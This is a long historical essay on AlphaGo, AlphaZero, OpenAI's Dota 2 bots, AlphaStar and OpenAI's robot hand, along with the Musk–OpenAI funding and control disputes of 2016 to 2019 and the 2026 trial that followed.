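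AlphaGo had already beaten a professional by the time the press wrote about a race. DeepMind played that match before Facebook's publicity began, and *Nature* set the date of the announcement, so it is hard to find a decision that DeepMind made because of Facebook. DeepMind probably influenced Facebook instead, since Tian and Zhu cited the 2014 paper by Silver and his colleagues as one of the results they were extending. DeepMind could watch Facebook's bots play on a public server, but Facebook could see nothing of AlphaGo.

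In its match against Fan, AlphaGo used 44 times as many GPUs as Darkforest had, and the gap would be much wider using Sutskever's second-hand figure of 5,000 rented GPUs for the whole project. But hardware during play doesn't explain the gap in results, because a version of AlphaGo on a single computer won 494 of 495 games against other leading programs. The value network, the training behind it and a much bigger team are better explanations.

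Facebook assigned one researcher, Tian, to Go, which suggests that it never planned to win. Tian told *Wired* that Go was attractive because it was so difficult, and the company hoped the work would improve the AI in its social network and prove the value of the field. One researcher was a sensible investment for those purposes, and he got a good result in under six months. Zuckerberg mentioned that Tian sat about 20 feet from his desk, which made the project look more central to Facebook than its staffing did. Facebook and DeepMind competed for attention in January 2016, but they were hardly racing to beat a champion. OpenAI was the rival that did reorganise itself around DeepMind's progress, and its co-founder Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

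### The match in Seoul

DeepMind's next opponent was Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in history. Mallaby says the company set out to create a bigger sensation than Deep Blue's 1997 match. It gathered all the media it could and offered a $1 million prize "just to lift the excitement". The paper was already out, so the match was purely a demonstration project.

Fan had joined DeepMind as an adviser after his defeat and played practice games against the program to look for weaknesses. The team fixed what he found and kept training the program. Lee had only the October games to study. He saw faults in them and predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. DeepMind knew far more about Lee than he knew about its program, and most public matches between people and machines have had the same imbalance.

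AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 between 9 and 15 March 2016, and DeepMind gave the prize to charity, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that a human professional would have played with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search results outweighed the low prior probability, and the move turned out to be very strong.

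In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was just as unexpected, and AlphaGo responded with a series of poor moves and lost. The same design probably explains this. If the policy network assigns a reply a tiny probability, the search is unlikely to examine it, so AlphaGo can miss a brilliant but unusual reply until the opponent plays it. Months of practice against Fan had not exposed the problem, which shows the risk of testing a system against opponents weaker than the one it will face. In a post after the match, which History of Information reproduces, Google presented the loss positively, saying that it had wanted to test AlphaGo's limits and Lee had found them. Google also admitted that DeepMind was still a long way from general intelligence.

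The match was good for DeepMind's standing at Google. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Google Brain leader Jeff Dean travelled to Seoul, where Brin told people that AlphaGo "actually does have an intuition". DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched worldwide. The publicity was a visible return on Google's money from a laboratory with little revenue. Mallaby estimates that Google came to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London.

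Go explains only part of that, because Google had bought DeepMind and promised it compute two years before the match. Control of the laboratory also remained in dispute after the win. By around 2017, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were in considerable tension, and Hassabis spent a long time trying to separate DeepMind from Google, without success. DeepMind's public success had made it more valuable to Google, which gave Google more reason to keep it.

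The win also made DeepMind's leaders comfortable, but a lead in games did not predict who would lead in language models. Mallaby calls the leaders "super chill" about OpenAI in 2016, although they had tried hard to stop Sutskever from leaving Google to join it. In his account, they were far ahead and stayed unworried until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Ending the project

Around New Year 2017, DeepMind had an improved version of AlphaGo play 60 fast online games against leading professionals, at first without disclosing what it was, and it won them all. In May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind then announced that AlphaGo would play no more competitive matches and moved its researchers to other problems, including the video game StarCraft II.

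IBM had stopped at the same point with Deep Blue, but DeepMind kept developing its method after retiring AlphaGo from competition. On 12 March 2016, the day of AlphaGo's third win over Lee, Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun, had congratulated the team and asked whether it could do the same "purely through reinforcement learning", with no human games (Netimperative, 2016). In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which did that. LeCun, a critic at a rival company, had publicly set this harder target, though he may not have influenced DeepMind's decision, since removing the human data was an obvious next step.

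AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. It merged the policy and value networks into one, and dropped both the human games and the quick games played to the end. Its training relied on the fact that search usually picks better moves than the network does on its own. The program played itself using search, recording how often the search tried each move and who won. It then trained the network to reduce

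(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, π is the share of the search's tries that went to it and p is the network's probability. The first part penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's shares. A better network improves the next search, which provides better data for training the network further.

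Within three days, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and it defeated that version 100–0. According to the tianpan.co summary, human knowledge had been "a ceiling, not a floor", meaning that it had limited how well the earlier program played. The score alone can't prove this, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. DeepMind's 2017 paper includes a more convincing comparison, in which a network of the same design was trained on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network but played worse.

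DeepMind soon extended the method in AlphaZero, which, according to Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), taught itself chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero played a wider range of games than either of IBM's machines, but all three were board games, in which a program has the exact rules and the whole position, and each game ends in a definite result.

Hassabis sometimes kept a team working on a problem after it had reached first place. DeepMind's next big target after Go was predicting the shapes of proteins, and within two years it had the best system in the world. The scientist leading the project wanted to declare victory and move on, but Hassabis refused because the predictions were not yet accurate enough to help anyone design a medicine. He had learned at Elixir that he could push a team towards something impossible, so he sat in on the protein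 team's meetings to hear whether the researchers still had plenty of ideas to try, and found that they did. He replaced the leader with John Jumper, and by 2020 the team had a system accurate enough to be useful. Hassabis and Jumper later won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

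## OpenAI's need for a big result and the choice of Dota 2, 2016 to 2017

On 19 February 2016, about three weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Elon Musk emailed OpenAI's leaders that they needed a significant result within six to nine months. OpenAI had launched ten weeks earlier. Musk wrote a good deal about DeepMind in the email but did not mention Go. He thought DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he preferred overestimating competitors to underestimating them.

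The rivalry with Google predated OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, begins with a May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Musk. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

Ilya Sutskever answered Musk's request ten hours later. He was sure that OpenAI could achieve a "conventionally significant result" in the time Musk had set, because its existing staff were very good. He said a field-altering result would be harder, riskier and take longer, but that there was a plan for that too.

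A research leader can schedule only the first kind of result. It usually comes from applying methods that already work to a problem people recognise as hard, so skilled staff with enough compute have a fair chance of delivering it on time. A field-altering result needs an idea that nobody has had yet. By separating the two, Sutskever could give Musk a date without applying it to OpenAI's most ambitious research. But a project with a deadline needs people and compute every week, and research without one can always be postponed to supply them.

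Musk's deadline passed in November 2016, and none of the released emails mentions a result that met it. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI missed it, because the compilation has no messages between late September 2016 and June 2017. But the first result that Musk treated as a turning point was the Dota 2 win, almost 18 months after his request.

### Competing for researchers

Musk wanted the result mainly to attract researchers. OpenAI was struggling to match its rivals' pay, and a public success might bring in people it could not win over with money. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the new staff "massive counteroffers". OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. In February 2016 Greg Brockman was offering recruits $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000. He told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered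 one of OpenAI's co-founders about $1.25 million a year. He also said that Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom he hoped to hire, $765,000, mostly in stock. Musk told him to go higher, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

The emails are better evidence of how OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind than of what DeepMind was doing. Altman wrote that DeepMind was "planning to go to war" over staff, while Mallaby describes its leaders as relaxed about OpenAI in 2016. Both could be right, since a company can try hard to keep its researchers without expecting a new competitor to overtake it.

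### Microsoft's discounted compute

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. It also wanted joint publicity, and for OpenAI to test its software and "evangelize" it to other developers. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel nauseous and that he wanted no contract at all. Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the evangelising. Four days after its first offer, Microsoft accepted an agreement that required no promotion and that either side could end at any time.

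Musk's aide Sam Teller said the new agreement was for "a full $50m" but did not explain whether he meant the list price of the computing or the size of the discount. The prices OpenAI later paid suggest he meant the list price. At $0.24 per GPU hour instead of $1.15, computing with a list price of $50 million would cost about $10.4 million, close to the original $10 million.

Musk had refused in 2016 to put an endorsement of Microsoft in a contract, but he gave one freely in 2017 after the company helped to pay for OpenAI's success at Dota 2. When OpenAI needed more compute for the project that year, Musk telephoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Musk's own lawyers. PC Gamer quotes the emails that followed the win, in which Nadella congratulated the founders and Musk promised to "make sure people know about Microsoft's help". Musk thanked the company on Twitter that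 night.

### The forecasts of summer 2017

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only part of the map. OpenAI started with the one-against-one version, in which two players fight over a single lane and the first to kill the opposing hero twice or destroy a tower wins.

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever forecast that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one game in a month. In the same email he wrote that the laboratory needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months to be able to accomplish its projects "even in theory". Each Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint.

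Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI live for The Verge, quote Brockman as testifying that Jakub Pachocki trained the first bot on 16 cores. Each week, he said, the team doubled the number of cores and the bot became "2x better". It takes six doublings to get from 16 cores to about 1,000, so on this account the first bot dates from around the start of May, which fits the emails. The weekly improvement is harder to check without knowing how the team measured it, and Brockman was recalling events from nine years earlier. Even so, a bot that kept improving with more hardware gave OpenAI a strong argument for buying more.

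Sutskever made that argument on 12 July, a month after his forecast. By then the bot had beaten the team's best test player, but people could still exploit its weaknesses. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected this to cost at most $12 million for hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He believed DeepMind had rented 5,000 for AlphaGo, but did not say he had based his target on that. He also wanted OpenAI to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020.

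Sutskever's first requirement was that OpenAI have the best AI results each year, and he tied this to money: "Increased funding needs will come lockstep with increased magnitude of results." Musk had asked in 2016 for one result to impress recruits, but Sutskever was now proposing a series, with each year's projects "even more extreme" and needing more expensive hardware. A laboratory on such a schedule can't easily pause, because a year without a striking result weakens its case for more funding.

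On 20 July he reported that the bot was "no longer exploitable" and on track to beat all humans within a month. The public win came about three weeks later. His June forecast was a month too optimistic, but still much more accurate than his promises about adversarial examples or the robot hand, most likely because the Dota bot got stronger with every day of training and he could extrapolate from its progress.

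### Demands on the rest of the laboratory

Musk also took research time away from OpenAI. In early 2017 he asked it to send a team to help his car company, Tesla, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. According to OpenAI, Sutskever, Brockman, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent significant time on this, and Karpathy then left to work for Tesla. Brockman testified that the work lasted several months and that OpenAI could not really refuse.

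Brockman also testified that OpenAI laid off five to ten people after Musk demanded a list of staff and their contributions, and that this hurt morale and made recruiting harder. As a defendant, Brockman had good reason to portray Musk as a bad manager. But if his account is right, Musk was undermining the recruiting that he had wanted a big result to help.

Adversarial examples are the only safety research mentioned in the unredacted parts of the three summer updates. In the same week as the first update, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training systems from human judgements, which later became central to making language models follow instructions, but Sutskever did not mention it. He listed only selected projects, so the omission is weak evidence of how much safety work OpenAI was doing, but it suggests which projects he thought would interest his main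 funder.

### Staging the match

The International, the annual Dota 2 championship run by the game's maker, Valve, was the obvious occasion for a demonstration. Brockman's default plan was to announce in advance that the bot had beaten the best one-on-one player, then let people play it at a terminal at the tournament. He met Musk on 13 July and told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk had agreed to an announcement around the tournament and had suggested that the bot play the best member of the winning team. Brockman preferred Musk's suggestion to his own plan and asked him to phone someone about it. OpenAI redacted that person's name when it published the messages.

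Brockman's default plan would have tested the bot more thoroughly, because many visitors could have tried odd tactics, which Sutskever had identified as its weakness the day before. A live match is a better show, though it gives one opponent only a few minutes to find a flaw. But it also risks a defeat in front of a large audience, so the change of plan is not evidence that anyone wanted to hide the bot's weaknesses.

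Valve's head, Gabe Newell, gave OpenAI more than $20 million, and in 2018 he was the only member of its informal advisory board.

### The win and its limits

On 11 August 2017 the bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a Ukrainian professional who had won the first International in 2011. The bot could not play the opponent Musk had suggested because the tournament did not yet have a winning team.

The bot could play only one hero, Shadow Fiend, and Ishutin had to use the same one. The bot also got exact positions and other data through the game's programming interface for bots, while he had to judge everything from the screen. DeepMind's Atari program had learned from the screen's pixels, so OpenAI's bot had an easier task in this respect. The match also did not involve teamwork, choosing heroes, or planning over a long game.

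Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was the first to defeat the world's best players in competitive esports, which he called vastly more complex than chess and Go. The bot had mastered only a small part of Dota 2, though the full game has far more possible situations and actions than chess or Go. Other players soon beat the bot with unusual tactics, such as luring the computer-controlled soldiers away from their normal path. Sutskever had been wrong in July when he told Musk that "unconventional" strategies no longer worked.

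The result was still significant in Sutskever's conventional sense. The bot had learned by self-play to beat professionals at a game that, unlike the classic board games, was fast and had hidden information. The result was also evidence that the method improved steadily with more compute.

### The win as a trigger for the control talks

At 9:17 that evening, Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time to make "the next step for OpenAI," which was to form a for-profit company. He called this "the triggering event" and asked them to meet the next day.

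The founders had been discussing a for-profit for at least a month. On 13 July Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be any longer. On 20 July Sutskever listed "designing the for-profit structure" among OpenAI's next tasks, along with negotiating a merger with the chip company Cerebras. The next day Brockman proposed combining AI research and hardware in a for-profit from 2018. The founders therefore had the idea before the win, though the win determined when serious negotiations began.

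Brockman gave the match a larger role in his testimony. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports him saying that the match convinced everyone in the organisation that compute was the key resource and that donations would not pay for enough of it. But OpenAI's published timeline dates its realisation that it would need billions of dollars to early 2017, months before the match. The leaders probably already believed this, and the win helped to persuade everyone else.

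The talks lasted about six weeks and soon turned to who would own and control the new company. Brockman testified that Altman first proposed equal shares, and that Musk rejected this and said he could start another AI company with a single tweet. According to DW, Altman told the jury that Musk had suggested taking 90% at the start but later softened this demand. Messages between Brockman and Zilis from 4 September describe Musk as fairly immovable on a stake of 50% to 60%. At one meeting in August, Musk became so angry that Brockman thought Musk might hit him, according to Piedmont Exedra's courtroom report.

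Musk testified that he had wanted a majority stake and four of seven board seats only at first, and that new shareholders would have diluted his control, according to PBS. His email of 13 September 2017 partly supports this. He proposed to appoint four directors while the other founders held three seats, which would have given him 57% of the votes. If the board grew to 16 members, his share would fall to 25%. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked any addition, so his control would have ended only with his side's consent.

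Sutskever and Brockman objected to the plan by email a week later. They wrote that it gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, even though he said he did not want such control. They shared his worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and for the same reason they opposed a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Nine minutes after their email, Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

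### Musk's account and the verdict

Musk attributes the breakdown to the others changing their minds. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes his testimony that they "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. Sutskever and Brockman's own email partly supports him. They admitted that they had been about to make a final commitment, had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of damaging the relationship, and had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions. However, they raised the problem before committing, and the control they objected to was real.

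OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued in his opening statement that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, not about OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk has described his aim as preventing one company from dominating AI. In July 2026 he said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on the field, and that founding it had unintentionally sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). In 2017 the two aims called for much the same things, because OpenAI could not counterbalance Google without results and hardware on a similar scale, and pursuing them meant racing Google.

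In 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Its verdict therefore does not settle what the founders had promised each other or why the talks had failed.

### Who chose Dota 2

Brockman testified that focusing on Dota was his idea. The released emails are consistent with this: Musk asks for a result without naming one, and he contributes money, a telephone call about compute and a suggestion for the opponent, but he never suggests the game. The emails don't confirm Brockman's account, because the team probably chose Dota during the nine months for which the compilation has no emails. Brockman also had a reason to favour this account, since OpenAI's defence benefited from making Musk's contribution look small.

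His account is still the most likely one. No document shows Musk choosing the game, and the only suggestion that Dota served Musk's purposes came from Eric Horvitz, who was guessing from outside. Musk's influence came mainly from money. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70% of OpenAI's cash donations. A funder with that much leverage can demand a success by a certain date and leave the choice of target to people who know what is feasible.

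DeepMind's influence is clearer in OpenAI's decision not to share the Dota technology. Brockman testified that OpenAI kept the work closed partly because DeepMind had a comparable project on another game but no results yet. OpenAI had earlier discussed withholding research for a different reason, safety. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the field got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group might use shared research to build something unsafe. That March, Brockman planned to tell *Wired* that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology.

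A bot that played one hero in one lane was hardly dangerous, so protecting a lead is a better explanation than safety. In the 20 July update, Sutskever had reported that DeepMind used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. He presented this as good news, but it also showed that DeepMind could quickly put OpenAI's research to use.

### Papers or demonstrations

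By November 2017 Brockman was counting on further demonstrations to solve OpenAI's money problem. In his journal he drafted what to tell Musk about funding: "hypothesis: after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world." He thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not make it move faster at that point. This is surprising, because Sutskever had urgently requested GPUs only four months earlier. It suggests that Brockman saw the robot hand and 5v5 projects at least partly as a way to raise money for later years.

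Musk judged OpenAI differently. On 31 January 2018 Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent him a chart of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had 83 submissions, and the leading universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that the measure was imperfect because not every company made publishing a priority. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders 42 minutes later and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

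Brockman replied that evening that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, so it was not trying to do well on that measure. He preferred to count working systems. On that count, OpenAI was level with DeepMind, because he saw only two major demonstrations in the previous five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-against-one Dota bot.

Brockman was right that counting papers is a poor way to judge a laboratory that doesn't try to publish many. But his own measure, a count of major demonstrations, was at least as skewed, and it favored OpenAI. AlphaZero had mastered three complete games, while the Dota bot played a restricted version of one game with a single hero and had lost to people using odd tactics. He also put DeepMind's Atari program on a separate, longer list of results popular with specialists, which kept DeepMind's total at one.

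The two men were really arguing about money, which neither count measured. Later that night Karpathy estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". Musk agreed that Tesla was the only realistic path, though owning the company gave him an obvious interest in that conclusion. Brockman wanted OpenAI to stay independent and grow to 900 people by the end of 2020, with a software team that combined algorithm development, public demonstrations and safety. Musk left the board three weeks later.

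## Preparing public matches in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2018 to 2019

After Musk left its board in February 2018, OpenAI kept preparing the demonstration Brockman had been counting on, a win at five-against-five Dota 2. By April the system was improving so sharply that some staff apparently worried AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought, according to a note from Shivon Zilis to Musk in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI began the main training run for this system, OpenAI Five, on 30 June 2018, less than eight weeks before that year's International.

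The team had learned from the 2017 match how hard it is to prepare a learning system for a fixed date. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Brockman recalls that the team first set targets such as beating a certain player by a certain day. When it missed one, nobody could say what to do differently. The team then started listing ideas to try by the following week and judged itself on whether it had tried them. Two weeks before the tournament, it put all its compute into one experiment.

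On the Monday of tournament week, a professional beat OpenAI's bot in a private test game by buying an item unusually early, which the bot had never seen in training. Retraining from scratch would have taken two weeks, so several people stayed up all night altering the training run already in progress. At 1 p.m. on Wednesday, the team heard that two of the world's best players would arrive at 4 p.m. The newest version of the bot played the opening badly, so an engineer set up Monday's version to play the opening before the newer one took over. The work was finished with 20 minutes to spare, and the combination won three games. Patches like this helped OpenAI win, but they make the games weaker evidence of what a single trained network could do alone.

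### How OpenAI Five learned

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that used existing methods at a much larger scale. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. About 7.5 times a second, each copy received some 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see, then chose one of thousands of possible actions. A typical game lasted 45 minutes, so each copy made about 20,000 choices before the winner was known.

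The result of a match alone would have given the network very little information about which choices were good. The team therefore also rewarded it for actions such as collecting resources, and subtracted the rewards the opposing side earned. Team members set these rewards by hand, using their knowledge of the game. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

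As in DeepMind's Atari program, later rewards counted for less. The team measured roughly how far ahead they still mattered with

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount. With γ at 0.9993, H is about three minutes. When the team took an already skilled version and raised H to between 6 and 12 minutes, it won more games. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for planning over such long periods. But OpenAI (2019) concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

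The network played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. By April 2019 it had played about 45,000 years of Dota. At the peak, the team used 1,536 GPUs to update the network and about as many to choose actions in the practice games. Together that was roughly five times the 600 GPUs the whole laboratory had in July 2017. By the last big match, updating the network had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Updating made up only about 30% of the run's cost. OpenAI rented the machines from Google, so DeepMind's parent company was supplying a rival's main demonstration project.

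### Surgery on a running system

Valve released several new versions of Dota 2 during the ten months of training, and the team kept adding heroes, items and information for the network to use. After such changes, the team altered the trained network and continued training it, a technique it called surgery. Researchers normally retrain from scratch in these cases.

The simplest case is adding units to a layer. Suppose one part of the network calculates 2a + 3b from two units, a and b. The team adds a third unit, c, with a weight of zero, so the sum becomes 2a + 3b + 0c and the network plays exactly as before. The weights leading into c start at random values, because if they were also zero, c would stay at zero throughout training. Training then gradually moves c's weight in the sum away from zero. The team used this method to double the size of the network's memory component on 26 August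 2018, which raised the number of adjustable values from 44 million to 157 million.

The team performed over twenty of these operations, about one every two weeks. One adapted OpenAI Five to a new version of the game eight days before its match against the world champions, too late to retrain from scratch. The team roughly estimated that restarting after every major change would have extended the project from 10 months to 40.

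Surgery also left OpenAI Five weaker than it could have been. After the public matches, the team trained a new system from scratch using only the final version of the game and the code. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original compute, and the new system won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The new run depended on lessons from the old one, so most of the original compute was not wasted. The team used a patched system in the public matches because it needed a strong player throughout development.

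### The 2018 losses

OpenAI removed restrictions from the game as the matches approached. In June 2018 both sides had to use the same five heroes. By 5 August they could choose from 18, and OpenAI had raised the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, much closer to a human's. That day the system won two games against a team of strong players, four of whom had played professionally. It lost the third after OpenAI let the audience choose bad heroes for it.

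The August games still had one large restriction. Each hero had a private courier, a creature that carries items, and opponents could not kill it. Normally a team shares a single courier that can be killed. The private couriers constantly delivered healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking instead of retreating. Players complained that this was not real Dota, and OpenAI switched to the normal rule less than a week before The International.

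OpenAI Five lost both of its games there, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in 51 minutes and to a group of Chinese stars in 45. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that the courier change was not responsible. The games can't confirm this, because the opponents were also much better than those of 5 August and a third party chose the heroes. Berner and colleagues' log also records that the team removed "'cheating' observations" when it changed the courier rule, so the version that won on 5 August probably received some information that human players didn't have.

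### OG and the public games

OpenAI was already using most of the project's compute on one network, so after the losses it trained for longer. The final version was trained with eight times as much compute as the one that lost. The team also spent several weeks trying to expand the pool of heroes from 17 to 25. The system's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but it was not improving fast enough to be ready for the next match, so the team went back to 17. OpenAI hosted that match, so the deadline was at least partly its own choice.

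On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The rules allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and banned items that let a player control several units at once. OG could not use most of the heroes its players had practised. This restricted version of Dota 2 still covered far more of the game than the 2017 bot had mastered.

Two games can't reveal many weaknesses, so OpenAI then let anyone play OpenAI Five online for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before play began. The 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once and could have found a reliable trick. These games are much better evidence of the system's strength than the match against OG, though they had the same restrictions and most opponents were not professionals.

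### DeepMind's league

DeepMind had meanwhile been working on StarCraft II, in which two players build bases and armies in real time and see only part of the map. Ordinary self-play works poorly in this game because strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a system can learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat an earlier one.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's league of competing agents. DeepMind trained main agents to beat every other agent, main exploiters to find weaknesses only in the main agents, and league exploiters to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. It regularly added frozen copies of all three types as opponents, and the final version included almost 900 of these copies.

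Main agents played about half of their games against frozen copies, which the league chose with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that copy and p controls how strongly the league favours hard opponents. If p is 2, a copy that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent therefore meets the first 25 times as often.

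AlphaStar also depended heavily on human games. Every agent began by imitating them, and training penalised it for straying too far from human play. DeepMind had trained a very successful Go program without human games two years earlier, but in a small-scale test, a StarCraft II agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

### The dispute over speed and the map

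In November 2018 Oriol Vinyals, who led DeepMind's AlphaStar project, said it was still a bit early to play people. The next month AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in private matches, which allow a laboratory to say nothing if it loses. Of the two players, Dario Wünsch played Protoss, one of the game's three races, although he specialised in another, and Grzegorz Komincz was among the ten best Protoss players. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, as it had with AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

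DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes the games as free of any restrictions, but every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map. AlphaStar also received data on all visible units at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or this wider view, noting that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either player.

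Average actions per minute are misleading because professionals press many keys that have no effect on the game. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines what players did in their fastest five seconds. In the second game between Komincz and AlphaStar, Komincz peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. But Komincz was switching between groups of units early in the game, while AlphaStar was directing individual soldiers in the decisive battle. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found nobody who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions per minute in combat. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every win over Komincz, with perfect accuracy.

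The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises an analysis that puts AlphaStar above 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time. Korzekwa found only six stretches above 500, so the two analyses may have covered different games or counted actions differently. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'.

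In the only public game in January, Komincz beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. His win doesn't prove that AlphaStar's earlier wins depended on seeing the whole map, because the new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the others, and he had already played five games against AlphaStar. But DeepMind's evidence against this explanation was also weak. DeepMind rated the camera version nearly as strong as the original on an internal scale, which did not test whether a person could find the version's flaws.

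Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, and his comparison is stronger evidence for this than DeepMind's averages are against it. However, Vinyals and colleagues later found that, in matches between programs, halving the limit on actions hardly reduced AlphaStar's rating, and removing the limit lowered it. They suggest that agents without a limit practised fast fighting at the expense of strategy. AlphaStar could therefore play well at lower speeds, but this doesn't show that the December version would have beaten Komincz at those speeds.

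### A blind test under tighter limits

For the next version, DeepMind agreed on the conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's maker. AlphaStar had to use a camera, play all three races, and take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Wünsch approved the conditions as fair, though by then he was on the team and an author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches.

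In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's public server against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final version played 30 games with each race and ranked above 99.8% of active players. These games are much stronger evidence of skill than the January matches because they covered more opponents and situations and avoided the objection that AlphaStar saw the whole map. But anonymity stopped opponents from studying AlphaStar and returning with a plan, which is how people had beaten OpenAI's 2017 bot. Komincz said in DeepMind's October post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), that he could still spot some weaknesses. A researcher quoted by Scientific American thought AlphaStar was not even close to the level of a world champion.

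DeepMind and OpenAI each described their 2019 results as firsts, but the claims depend on which match conditions the reader thinks matter. In January DeepMind announced the first AI to defeat a top professional at StarCraft II. In April OpenAI pointed out that both laboratories had previously lost their live matches against professionals, and called its win over OG the first by an AI against professionals on a livestream. That ignores OpenAI's own public win over Danil Ishutin in 2017. In October DeepMind claimed the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game, which OpenAI Five had played with.

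### The robot hand

OpenAI's other long-promised demonstration was a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's control networks entirely in simulation. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so their method, automatic domain randomization, kept changing details such as the size of the cube and widened the range of changes as the networks improved. After learning to handle a huge variety of simulated hands and cubes, the networks could treat the real ones as another variation.

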